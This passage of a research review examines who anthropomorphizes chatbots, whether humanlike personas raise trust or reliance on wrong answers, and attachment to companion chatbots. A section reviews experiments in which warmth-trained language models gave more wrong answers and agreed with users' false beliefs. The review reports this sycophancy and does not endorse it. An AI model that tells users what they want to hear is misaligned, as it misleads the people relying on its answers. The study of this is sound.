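Five of the six predictors in that model are beliefs about AI's agency and consciousness, and personal and social attitudes towards it. This is a little circular, since someone who thinks that AI in general has a mind will naturally say the same of Replika. The sixth is the wish for company. Guingrich and Graziano emphasize that it appears in both models, but in the smaller one its coefficient is only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for positive personal attitudes to AI. The coefficients may not be strictly comparable, but the wish for company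 seems to add little once a researcher knows what someone thinks of AI.

### Country, age and gender

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found larger differences between countries than between most other groups. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 on average. Those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29 on average.

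The researchers identified these two clusters after seeing the results, which always exaggerates the gap somewhat. Even if all ten countries were the same, separating the six highest averages from the four lowest would produce a gap of about 0.18 by chance. The actual gap was 0.69, so most of it is probably real. That gap is a little under 0.6 standard deviations, and many people in the lower cluster still rated the chatbot higher than many people in the higher one.

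The cause is less clear. People in some countries may choose high ratings more readily whatever the question, and the chatbot may converse better in some languages than in others. Cultural distance from the United States correlated with human-likeness at 0.52, but with only ten countries this was not statistically significant. The Japanese participants were in the lower cluster, which counts against the common suggestion that Japan's traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people readier to anthropomorphize machines.

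Ratings rose with age and then fell. The published coefficients put the peak at about age 48, although with rounding it could be anywhere from 45 to 53. The same coefficients imply that a 48-year-old would rate the chatbot about half a point higher than a 20-year-old would and 0.3 points higher than a 70-year-old would. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, or between people who had used AI a lot and those who had used it little.

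Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) did find a gender difference in a much larger American study, *From tools to thieves*. They collected almost 12,000 answers to the prompt "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024, then used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". "AI is a teacher" scores as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher". Women, older people and people of colour tended to choose more humanlike metaphors.

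The two studies may not conflict. With 1,100 participants, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could easily have missed a gender difference smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations. They also asked about one chatbot straight after a conversation, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general. And a humanlike metaphor need not be friendly, since "thief" was among the common answers.

### Childhood, personality and autism

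Children who pretend a lot tend to anthropomorphize more. Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others' Minds*, questioned 90 children aged five, seven and nine about role play and gave them the child form of the IDAQ. Those who pretended to be animals, other people or machines anthropomorphized technology and inanimate nature more. Those who often played with an invisible friend anthropomorphized more in general. Severson and Woodard suggest that pretending and anthropomorphizing both involve imagining another mind, and that they are linked either because some children are better at this or because practice in one carries over to the other. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it did not follow the children into adulthood.

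Anthropomorphism does not simply decline as children get older. In earlier research that Severson and Woodard review, nine-year-olds anthropomorphized animals more than five-year-olds did, while anthropomorphism of technology and nature did not change significantly between those ages.

The evidence on personality is thin. Fabes and colleagues cite work in which openness and neuroticism moderated people's responses to chatbots, but those responses can include more than seeing a chatbot as humanlike. In the Replika trial, extraverts appeared to anthropomorphize less in the model with 20 predictors, but no personality trait remained in the more credible model with six predictors.

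*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* describes greater anthropomorphism as a consistent finding among adults who have an autism diagnosis or many autistic traits, though it reports a different relationship in early adolescents. The adult finding is surprising because many autistic people have difficulty inferring what others think. Results also depend on the measure. According to Severson and Woodard, autistic adults personify objects more than other adults do, but when they watch animated shapes, they do not show the brain activity that other people show when thinking about minds. Neither result shows how autistic people perceive a chatbot, which, unlike a toy or a moving triangle, can explain in words what it supposedly thinks.

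### Does understanding the technology help?

There is little evidence that people who know how a language model works find it less humanlike. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that anthropomorphism is automatic and occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. Their own evidence is the growing use of anthropomorphic terms in hundreds of thousands of research articles, but a researcher can write that a model "knows" something without believing that it has a mind.

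Most chatbot users don't seem to rule out conscious AI either. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 107 of 123 respondents had used a chatbot based on a language model, and only 11 respondents thought it completely unlikely that AI could have subjective experience. At least 96 of the users therefore left the possibility open, though the question was about AI in general, not the chatbots they had used.

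An experiment gives better evidence about the effect of a short explanation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialized knowledge of AI or computer science to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

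The companion video raised these ratings, but explaining the mechanism or presenting the chatbot as a tool did not change them. The researchers found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. Five minutes of explanation may be too little to change anyone's view, and years of technical training might do more. Still, the result suggests that advertising can make a chatbot seem more humanlike before users encounter its persona, and that a brief technical explanation may not undo the effect.

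### What lasts and what changes within a week

Some of these predictors barely change over a few weeks of chatbot use. Country and age are practically fixed, and autistic traits and a general desire for control are lasting characteristics. Attitudes to AI do change, though probably more slowly than moods. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became 34% more humanlike over their study.

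Other influences work within minutes, as the companion video and the reminder of a close relationship did. The wish for company can change within a week. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the two groups started with similar scores for this wish, but on day 7 the Replika users averaged 1.95 on the five-point scale and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was about the same on day 14 and was no longer significant on day 21. Daily conversations with a chatbot may therefore strengthen the wish that makes people anthropomorphize it, although the trial did not test whether the increase led users to anthropomorphize the chatbot more.

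Answers on day 1 about wanting company predicted anthropomorphism on day 21 about as well as on day 7, so they must also reflect something that lasts at least three weeks. A single answer mixes this with how the person feels that day, and a developer who used it to choose a persona would need to ask again to tell the two apart. Age and country don't change with a person's mood, but they are much less informative about whether a particular person is looking for company.

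## How seeing a chatbot as humanlike affects trust

Designers often give chatbots names, faces and friendly manners to make people trust them more, and much of the research supports this approach. *Talking body*, a paper on how voices and bodies affect people's views of artificial agents, cites two meta-analyses. One covered 78 studies of robots and found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other covered 108 samples of people using robots, chatbots and other service technology, and also found a positive effect. For text chatbots, Klein's meta-analysis, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), combined 142 papers with 41,642 participants and found that humanlike cues had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. But that average covers attitudes, feelings, rapport and behaviour as well as trust, so the effect on trust alone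 may differ.

Papers on the subject often merge three questions that need different evidence:

- Does humanlike design raise trust? Researchers can find out by assigning designs at random.
- Do people who find a chatbot more humanlike trust it more? A survey can answer this, but not whether one causes the other.
- Does a lasting trait, such as anthropomorphic tendency, change the effect of the design? This requires both randomly assigned designs and a measure of the trait.

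### Testing the claim in six countries

The second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effect of design on 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone knew they were talking to a language model. The researchers varied two sets of features separately, which produced four versions of the same chatbot:

| Features | Humanlike setting | Plain setting |
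|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Human emoji and a name such as Alex; informal language and emojis; replies that varied in speed and length | Robot emoji; neutral language; consistently fast replies |
| Conversational sociability | Empathy and warmth; friendly follow-up questions; a manner adapted to the user's | A factual manner focused on the task |

Together, the two humanlike settings raised perceived human-likeness by the 0.39 points mentioned earlier. Humanlike design characteristics alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. These add up to almost exactly the combined effect, so neither seems to have strengthened the other. The combined effect is about 0.32 standard deviations, which is noticeable but modest.

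The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. If a participant sent 40 points, the AI received 120. The participant would then finish with 120 points if the AI returned 60, or with 60 points if it returned nothing. Participants gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

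Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Because a study with too few participants can miss a real effect, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a chosen size. These tests ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more between the versions. With about 600 people per version, the true difference between the two extremes is probably within about 0.11 standard deviations of zero.

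However, the game measures only trust in the AI's generosity, while most chatbot users need to know whether an answer is right. The researchers asked about that too, and self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. They also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points. In a single round such a player would keep everything, so anyone who took this literally would have sent nothing, however friendly the chatbot had been.

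Participants sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one. The humanlike version also wrote longer replies without being instructed to, and these may have encouraged users to write more. A humanlike persona can therefore increase engagement without increasing trust.

One reason for the difference from earlier research may be that all four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the plain version probably conversed well. Some earlier experiments compared versions that differed more. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several in which adding a voice to text raised trust. In another, a customer service agent that called itself "I" and paused before replying gained more trust than one that replied instantly and never referred to itself.

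The conversations also lasted only about four minutes and covered harmless everyday subjects. Trust may work differently when people are worried about their health. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experiments on medical chatbots in which empathic replies made the chatbot seem warmer and raised trust. The version of GPT-4o used dates from August 2024, and newer models may produce a more convincing humanlike persona.

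### Opposite patterns in Brazil and Japan

The effects differed between countries, which the averages do not show. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, one version, which combined the human name, emojis and informal language with a factual manner, had the opposite effects on all three measures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with humanlike machines may raise their expectations and make them quicker to notice inauthenticity.

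A simpler explanation is that a chatbot that uses slang and emojis but shows no interest in the user might seem odd anywhere. Japanese participants also did not find the fully humanlike version significantly more humanlike than the plain one, so their reactions may have had nothing to do with a stronger impression of human-likeness. The difference was not significant in Egypt or India either, only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

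Chance could also have produced some of these results. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations but not smaller ones. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, 108 comparisons in all. If design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level. These false positives would tend to occur together, because someone who likes a chatbot will probably also want to use it again and say they trust it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing definite conclusions about particular countries.

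By contrast, *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more in Eastern cultures and less where individualism was higher. But it analyses anthropomorphism alongside perceptions such as usefulness, so the finding may reflect how people's impressions correlate rather than the effect of changing a chatbot's persona.

### Competence, warmth and empathy

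Humanlike design did not change how competent participants thought the chatbot was or how well they thought it shared their goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may explain why trust did not rise, and conclude that human-likeness increases trust only when combined with competence and shared purpose. Their experiment did not vary competence or shared purpose, so it could not test that conclusion.

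Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, did vary competence. They recruited 115 people, mostly young adults, for more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. Participants discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships and rated each combination on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal had these effects, in points:

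| Quality varied | Human-likeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant | Not significant |

The chatbot's competence affected trust almost four times as much as its warmth did, but had no detectable effect on how humanlike it seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more humanlike but did not increase trust. Human-likeness and trust can therefore depend on different parts of a persona.

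Even the effects of warmth and cognitive empathy on trust may come partly from making the chatbot seem competent. When the researchers varied competence directly, trust rose by about 0.78 points for every point of perceived competence. At that rate, the extra competence people saw in the warmest chatbot would account for about half of warmth's effect on trust, and the equivalent increase for cognitive empathy would account for all of cognitive empathy's effect. This calculation is rough because a different group of people tested empathy. But the instruction to show more cognitive empathy raised perceived competence much more than perceived cognitive empathy, which rose by only 0.31 points.

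Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that warmth raised trust more when the chatbot was competent, so their results do not support the idea that human-likeness raises trust only in combination with competence. With 58 participants, they could have missed a modest difference, and they did not vary whether the chatbot seemed to share the user's goals.

Other experiments suggest that how much warmth matters depends on the rest of the design. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which warmth produced more trust than competence in a humanlike chatbot, while the reverse was true in a machinelike one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the findings on warmth as mixed. In one study it cites, warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In another, users trusted an extroverted financial adviser more,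 even though it gave worse advice.

For most products, the choice is between medium and high warmth, and Kadambi and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between those two levels. Nearly all of warmth's effect came from the step between minimal and medium. Participants in that study also tried nine versions in succession and could compare them, whereas most users know only the default. This can matter because, according to *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, studies of appearance tend to detect differences in perceived human-likeness when each participant sees several designs, but not when each sees only one.

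### Do people who see more human-likeness trust more?

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, asked 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, to get investment advice from a simulated AI adviser. The researchers randomly varied its picture (a computer or a human photo), its name (a bot number or "David") and its communication style. They then measured cognitive trust, based on the adviser's apparent competence, and affective trust, based on its apparent warmth and goodwill.

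Perceived human-likeness correlated with both cognitive trust (0.39) and affective trust (0.59). But none of the three design features (a humanlike communication style, a photo and a name) had a significant effect on either kind of trust. The communication style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photo by about 0.20, and the name by almost nothing.

Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that design affects trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more humanlike. That is possible, but their experiment was too small to confirm it. Communication style changed perceived human-likeness by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the correlations with trust were entirely causal, a change of that size would raise cognitive trust by about 0.07 standard deviations and affective trust by about 0.10. The experiment could reliably detect only effects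 of about 0.16 or more. The results would look much the same if seeing the adviser as humanlike had no effect on trust, and some people simply liked the adviser or rated everything highly.

The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues is a slightly better test because its two extreme versions differed more in perceived human-likeness. If the same correlations held there and were entirely causal, trust should have risen by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations. That is just outside the range consistent with the trust game results, which suggests that at least part of the correlation is not causal. The comparison is imperfect because sending points in a game differs from rating an adviser.

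#### Financial knowledge and perceived risk

Reani and colleagues also asked participants how much they knew about finance. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.25 points more cognitive trust among participants whose knowledge was one standard deviation below the average, and 0.17 points more among those one standard deviation above it. For affective trust, the figures were 0.42 and 0.34. These differences are statistically significant but small, and accounting for them explained at most another half a percentage point of the variation in either kind of trust.

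Financial knowledge also made some difference to how risky people thought the advice was to follow. Participants with more cognitive trust saw less risk, so human-likeness was indirectly associated with lower perceived risk, especially among people who knew little about finance. But among more knowledgeable participants with a similar level of trust, those who found the adviser more humanlike tended to see more risk. Overall, perceived human-likeness was associated with slightly higher perceived risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take an emotional tone as a sign of salesmanship. Their full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

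#### Social anxiety and trust

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a much higher correlation in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, a survey of 501 students in southwest China. Students who attributed more personality and empathy to AI tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.79. They answered every questionnaire in a single survey, without first using a particular chatbot. The trust questionnaire also covered moral trust, so it may partly measure the same attitude as the questionnaire on human qualities.

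Socially anxious students trusted AI somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.22, and perceived intelligence accounted for most of that association. Li and colleagues did not find that anthropomorphism weakened the link between perceived intelligence and trust, though they had expected it to, on the theory that humanlike AI raises expectations it cannot meet. Anthropomorphism did change the link between social anxiety and perceived intelligence. Anxious students thought AI more intelligent only if they attributed few human qualities to it, and even then the difference was small. Li and colleagues speculate that anxious students who see AI as humanlike expect it to be socially skilled and so judge its intelligence more harshly, but a single survey cannot confirm this.

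#### Where the two separate

The contrast between experiments and surveys also appears in the review by Abramson and colleagues. Only five of its 33 studies concern anthropomorphism. One followed people who already used a virtual assistant, and those who saw it as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. The other four were experiments with mixed results. In one, humanlike explanations did not increase trust. The five studies averaged 197 participants, so some may have missed small effects. Of all 33 studies, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it.

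Perceived human-likeness and trust sometimes move in opposite directions. In *CompanionSim* (2026), where people rated companion-like chatbots, older participants found the chatbots more humanlike than younger participants did but had less affective trust in them. People had less cognitive and affective trust in chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, and also found them less humanlike, so an overly intimate persona may make a chatbot seem less human. Statements that the chatbot was an AI reduced cognitive trust, though the paper does not report a drop in human-likeness.

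### Does the effect of design depend on the person?

There is very little evidence on whether people's tendency to anthropomorphize changes how humanlike design affects their trust. Schimmelpfennig, Kadambi, Reani and their colleagues report no test of this in their three experiments. The closest result is an exploratory comparison of Brazil and Japan, which concerns differences between countries rather than individuals. The 2010 finding that questionnaire scores predict trust is only a correlation, so it does not show whether the tendency changes the effect of design.

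In the study by Reani and colleagues, financial knowledge changed the association between trust and how humanlike people found the adviser. They conclude that knowledgeable people are less swayed by humanlike cues, and suggest that developers could ask new users about their expertise and give the more knowledgeable ones a less warm adviser. But the result does not show that knowledge changed how the adviser's design affected trust, and on average the design had no detectable effect. A developer who followed the suggestion could make the adviser less warm without changing how much anyone trusted it.

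The average result in six countries doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that humanlike design raised trust by 0.16 standard deviations in the half of the population with a strong anthropomorphic tendency and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect would be zero, as in the trust game, and it would also be zero if design had no effect on anyone's trust. But in the first case, a single default would be wrong for half of the population.

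Distinguishing these possibilities requires large samples. An estimate of how much a persona's effect differs between two halves of a sample is half as precise as an estimate of its average effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had about 1,200 people using the most and least humanlike versions, enough to reliably detect an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. If they had measured anthropomorphic tendency and split the sample by it, they could have detected a difference of about 0.32 between the halves, the size of the difference in this example. Detecting a difference of 0.16 would have required about 4,800 people, and more if the questionnaire placed some of them in the wrong half.

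## When trust becomes reliance on wrong answers

Extra trust in a chatbot is harmless when its answers are right. A persona could increase overreliance by making people more likely to accept wrong answers, or by making the model give more wrong answers.

### Counting the wrong advice that people accept

In most experiments on overreliance, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and may then change their own. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone who agrees with a wrong AI was persuaded by it or was already mistaken. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that first answers let researchers compare the actual result with the best result that the person and the AI could have achieved together.

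*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for two measures devised by Schemmer and colleagues: the share of wrong advice that people rightly reject and the share of right advice that they rightly accept. Subtracting each from 1 gives the corresponding errors:

Wrong advice accepted = right first answers abandoned after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

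Right advice rejected = wrong first answers kept after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each disagrees with an AI on 40 of them. For each person, the AI is right on 20 of those 40 and the user is right on the other 20.

| Invented figures | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust in the AI | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
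| Answers changed after right advice | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Answers changed after wrong advice | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 60% |
| Net gain in right answers | 12 | 0 |

Ana and Ben report the same trust and change the same number of answers, 24 each, but only Ana benefits from the advice.

These measures count only cases in which the user and the AI disagree at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. But excluding agreement leaves out users who start with a wrong answer and hear the AI confirm it, which is how a sycophantic chatbot would do harm. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that counts any wrong final answer matching the AI's as overreliance. This approach includes those cases, but it also counts mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

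### Intelligence, feelings and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice attributed to ChatGPT and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right only about 62% of the time.

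Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of the questions and changed their answer in 58% of those cases. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%. These averages imply that they accepted roughly 57% of the wrong advice and 60% of the right advice, so they were much more like Ben than Ana. Colombatto and colleagues analysed all changes of answer together, which measures overreliance only indirectly, but people who took more advice in this task probably accepted more wrong advice too.

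Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less. The evidence for the link with intelligence is strong, but the effect is modest. According to the published coefficient, someone whose intelligence rating was one standard deviation higher changed about 8 percentage points more of their disputed answers, which is far less than the variation in how often people took advice.

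The link with feelings is less certain. The researchers planned for 200 participants, found the results inconclusive and kept recruiting. Adding participants after seeing the results makes ordinary significance tests less reliable, but their Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to such a design, still supported both links. They suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and that feelings might matter differently for advice about relationships or mental health than for questions about populations.

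People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). A survey of trust alone would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people more likely to follow its advice.

### Presenting a model as a machine, a tool or a companion

People formed their own views of ChatGPT, so those correlations don't show what would happen if their views changed. Experiments can test this by presenting the same system in different ways. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) changed people's beliefs about a chatbot beforehand and found that this could make the same chatbot seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

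Chen and colleagues also tested reliance. In their second experiment, 604 people who seldom or never used language models watched the machine, tool or companion video, or no video. They then answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

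Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, with no significant differences between groups. Yet in the first experiment, people who watched the tool video reported more trust in language models' output than people who watched the companion video (4.8 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale).

The machine video's one effect was that people who watched it agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers less often, 57% of the time compared with 62% for all participants. Chen and colleagues think the video may have made people more vigilant. But half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so agreeing with fewer of them is not necessarily an improvement. Participants overall got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself.

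The experiment also did not record what participants would have answered before seeing Theta's answer. They agreed with Theta about 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, probably because the questions invite common misconceptions. Much of the apparent overreliance may therefore have been participants agreeing with a wrong answer they already had in mind.

As in the ChatGPT study, people who attributed more cognitive abilities to language models agreed with Theta more. Attributing emotions to them made no detectable difference. One extra point on the seven-point cognitive scale would raise agreement from about 75% to 78%. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point. Even if seeing a model as cleverer makes people rely on it more, that increase would add less than 2 percentage points to agreement, far too little to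 detect with groups of 150.

### Which users accept wrong advice?

Researchers on AI advice have given little attention to personality. Only two of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis recorded personality traits. Twenty of the 22 used participants without relevant expertise, and people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more, especially when the task is complex. *Knowing About Knowing* reports that an illusion of competence can also stop people from relying on AI appropriately.

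Need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, is another plausible predictor. Raees and Papangelis found that designs which make people think before accepting advice tended to improve reliance. This doesn't show that people who enjoy thinking will do it unprompted when a chatbot offers an easy answer.

The most direct evidence on anthropomorphic tendency is the 2025 experiment by Basoah and colleagues, in which IDAQ scores had almost no correlation with accepting a model's suggestions. This is consistent with the results on ChatGPT and Theta, since a person who attributes feelings to many things doesn't necessarily think a chatbot knows the answer. A questionnaire about how competent people expect AI to be might predict overreliance better, but it would measure an opinion of AI more than a lasting tendency to see human qualities in things.

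### Training a model to be warm

A warm persona can also lead to wrong answers without changing the user. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. They instructed it to sound like the user's closest friend, offer reassurance, validate feelings and use an inclusive "we", while keeping the facts the same. The instructions are printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

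The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They compared each with its original version on four sets of questions:

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
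| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. In one example, a user asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat. The warm version of Llama-70b welcomed the question and then wrongly answered that it does.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness in the question, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness had no significant effect.

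When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already less accurate when the user suggested nothing, so sycophancy doesn't explain the whole gap. Only about 4 of the 11 points are additional errors associated with the user's false belief. When the user was also emotional, the gap was 12.1 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models'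 error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling models to be warm without retraining them produced smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

#### How much of the loss comes from warmth?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply published in October, argues that much of the decline in accuracy comes from the training data, which was drawn from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Training a model on text unlike what it would normally produce can make it less accurate, whatever the tone. The reply bases its argument on control models trained on the same data, which were used to separate this effect from that of warm rewriting.

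This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which learned from the same conversations and lost little or no accuracy. The cold rewriting may have improved accuracy by making answers more direct, which offset the damage from the data. In that case, comparing warm models with cold ones would exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

In the reply, researchers still found that using reinforcement learning to reward empathy made the model more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about beliefs. They concluded that the effects depend on the task, the model and the training method. They also found that adapting the tone to the task was better for honesty and reducing sycophancy, while explicit warmth training gave more consistent gains in empathy.

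*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports modest losses on the same standard knowledge test after its own fine-tuning and describes them as consistent with the warmth experiments. The losses only weakly support those experiments' findings, because four of the five warm models did not lose accuracy on that test.

The models in the warmth experiments date from 2024, and companies may now balance warmth and accuracy better. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. Of the sycophantic failures it identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests, like those used for the warm models, may miss much of the problem. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but they then more often failed to validate users who deserved it. About half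 of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test, two of four assistants still had this problem when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth.

### Do traits change what a persona does?

None of these experiments shows that a lasting trait changes how much a warm or humanlike persona increases overreliance. Colombatto et al. and Chen et al. measured what people thought of language models but did not vary a chatbot's persona. The warmth experiments varied the persona but had no human users.

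The experiment by Basoah and colleagues comes closest, because the same people used two versions of a model. Anthropomorphic tendency was almost unrelated to accepting suggestions from either version, so it can hardly have changed the difference between them. But the versions differed in dialect rather than warmth, and the correlations cover suggestions in general, not just wrong ones.

Claims that a humanlike persona makes particular users rely on wrong answers therefore rest mostly on trust ratings. One example is the finding that financial knowledge weakens the link between human-likeness and trust. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 Americans from four generations and varied whether a simulated model spoke aloud and called itself "I". That design can show whether age changes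 the effect of humanlike cues, but it measured anthropomorphism and trust as outcomes. The trust game measured behaviour, but not reliance on answers.

A warm persona could still harm some users more than others, even if it is no more persuasive than a plain one. Suppose that a warm version of the AI contradicts Ana's and Ben's right answers 27 times in 100 instead of 20, and that each accepts the same share of wrong advice as before. Ana's errors from bad advice rise from 6 to about 8, and Ben's from 12 to about 16. The warm version adds about twice as many errors for Ben as for Ana, but the plain version is more accurate for both, so this difference alone is no reason to give them different personas.

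## Who becomes attached to or dependent on a chatbot

Some people return to a chatbot for company rather than for answers, and even an accurate chatbot could harm them. A warm persona may draw certain users into a bond they would be better off without. Researchers measure such bonds in several ways that sound alike, but a result for one measure often does not hold for another.

### Attachment, dependence and problematic use

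Attachment is the simplest to ask about. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they "feel attached to" their chatbot. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, asked users to rate themselves on seven-point scales, including one from no emotional bond to a strong one. A user could choose the top answer on either scale and still be content.

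Emotional dependence involves need and distress, and the scale Fang and colleagues used measures both. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life, and it doesn't require affection. One of Heng and Zhang's six items is "I tried to reduce my use of CAI [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful." A student who can't stop asking a chatbot to do her coursework might agree with that statement without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

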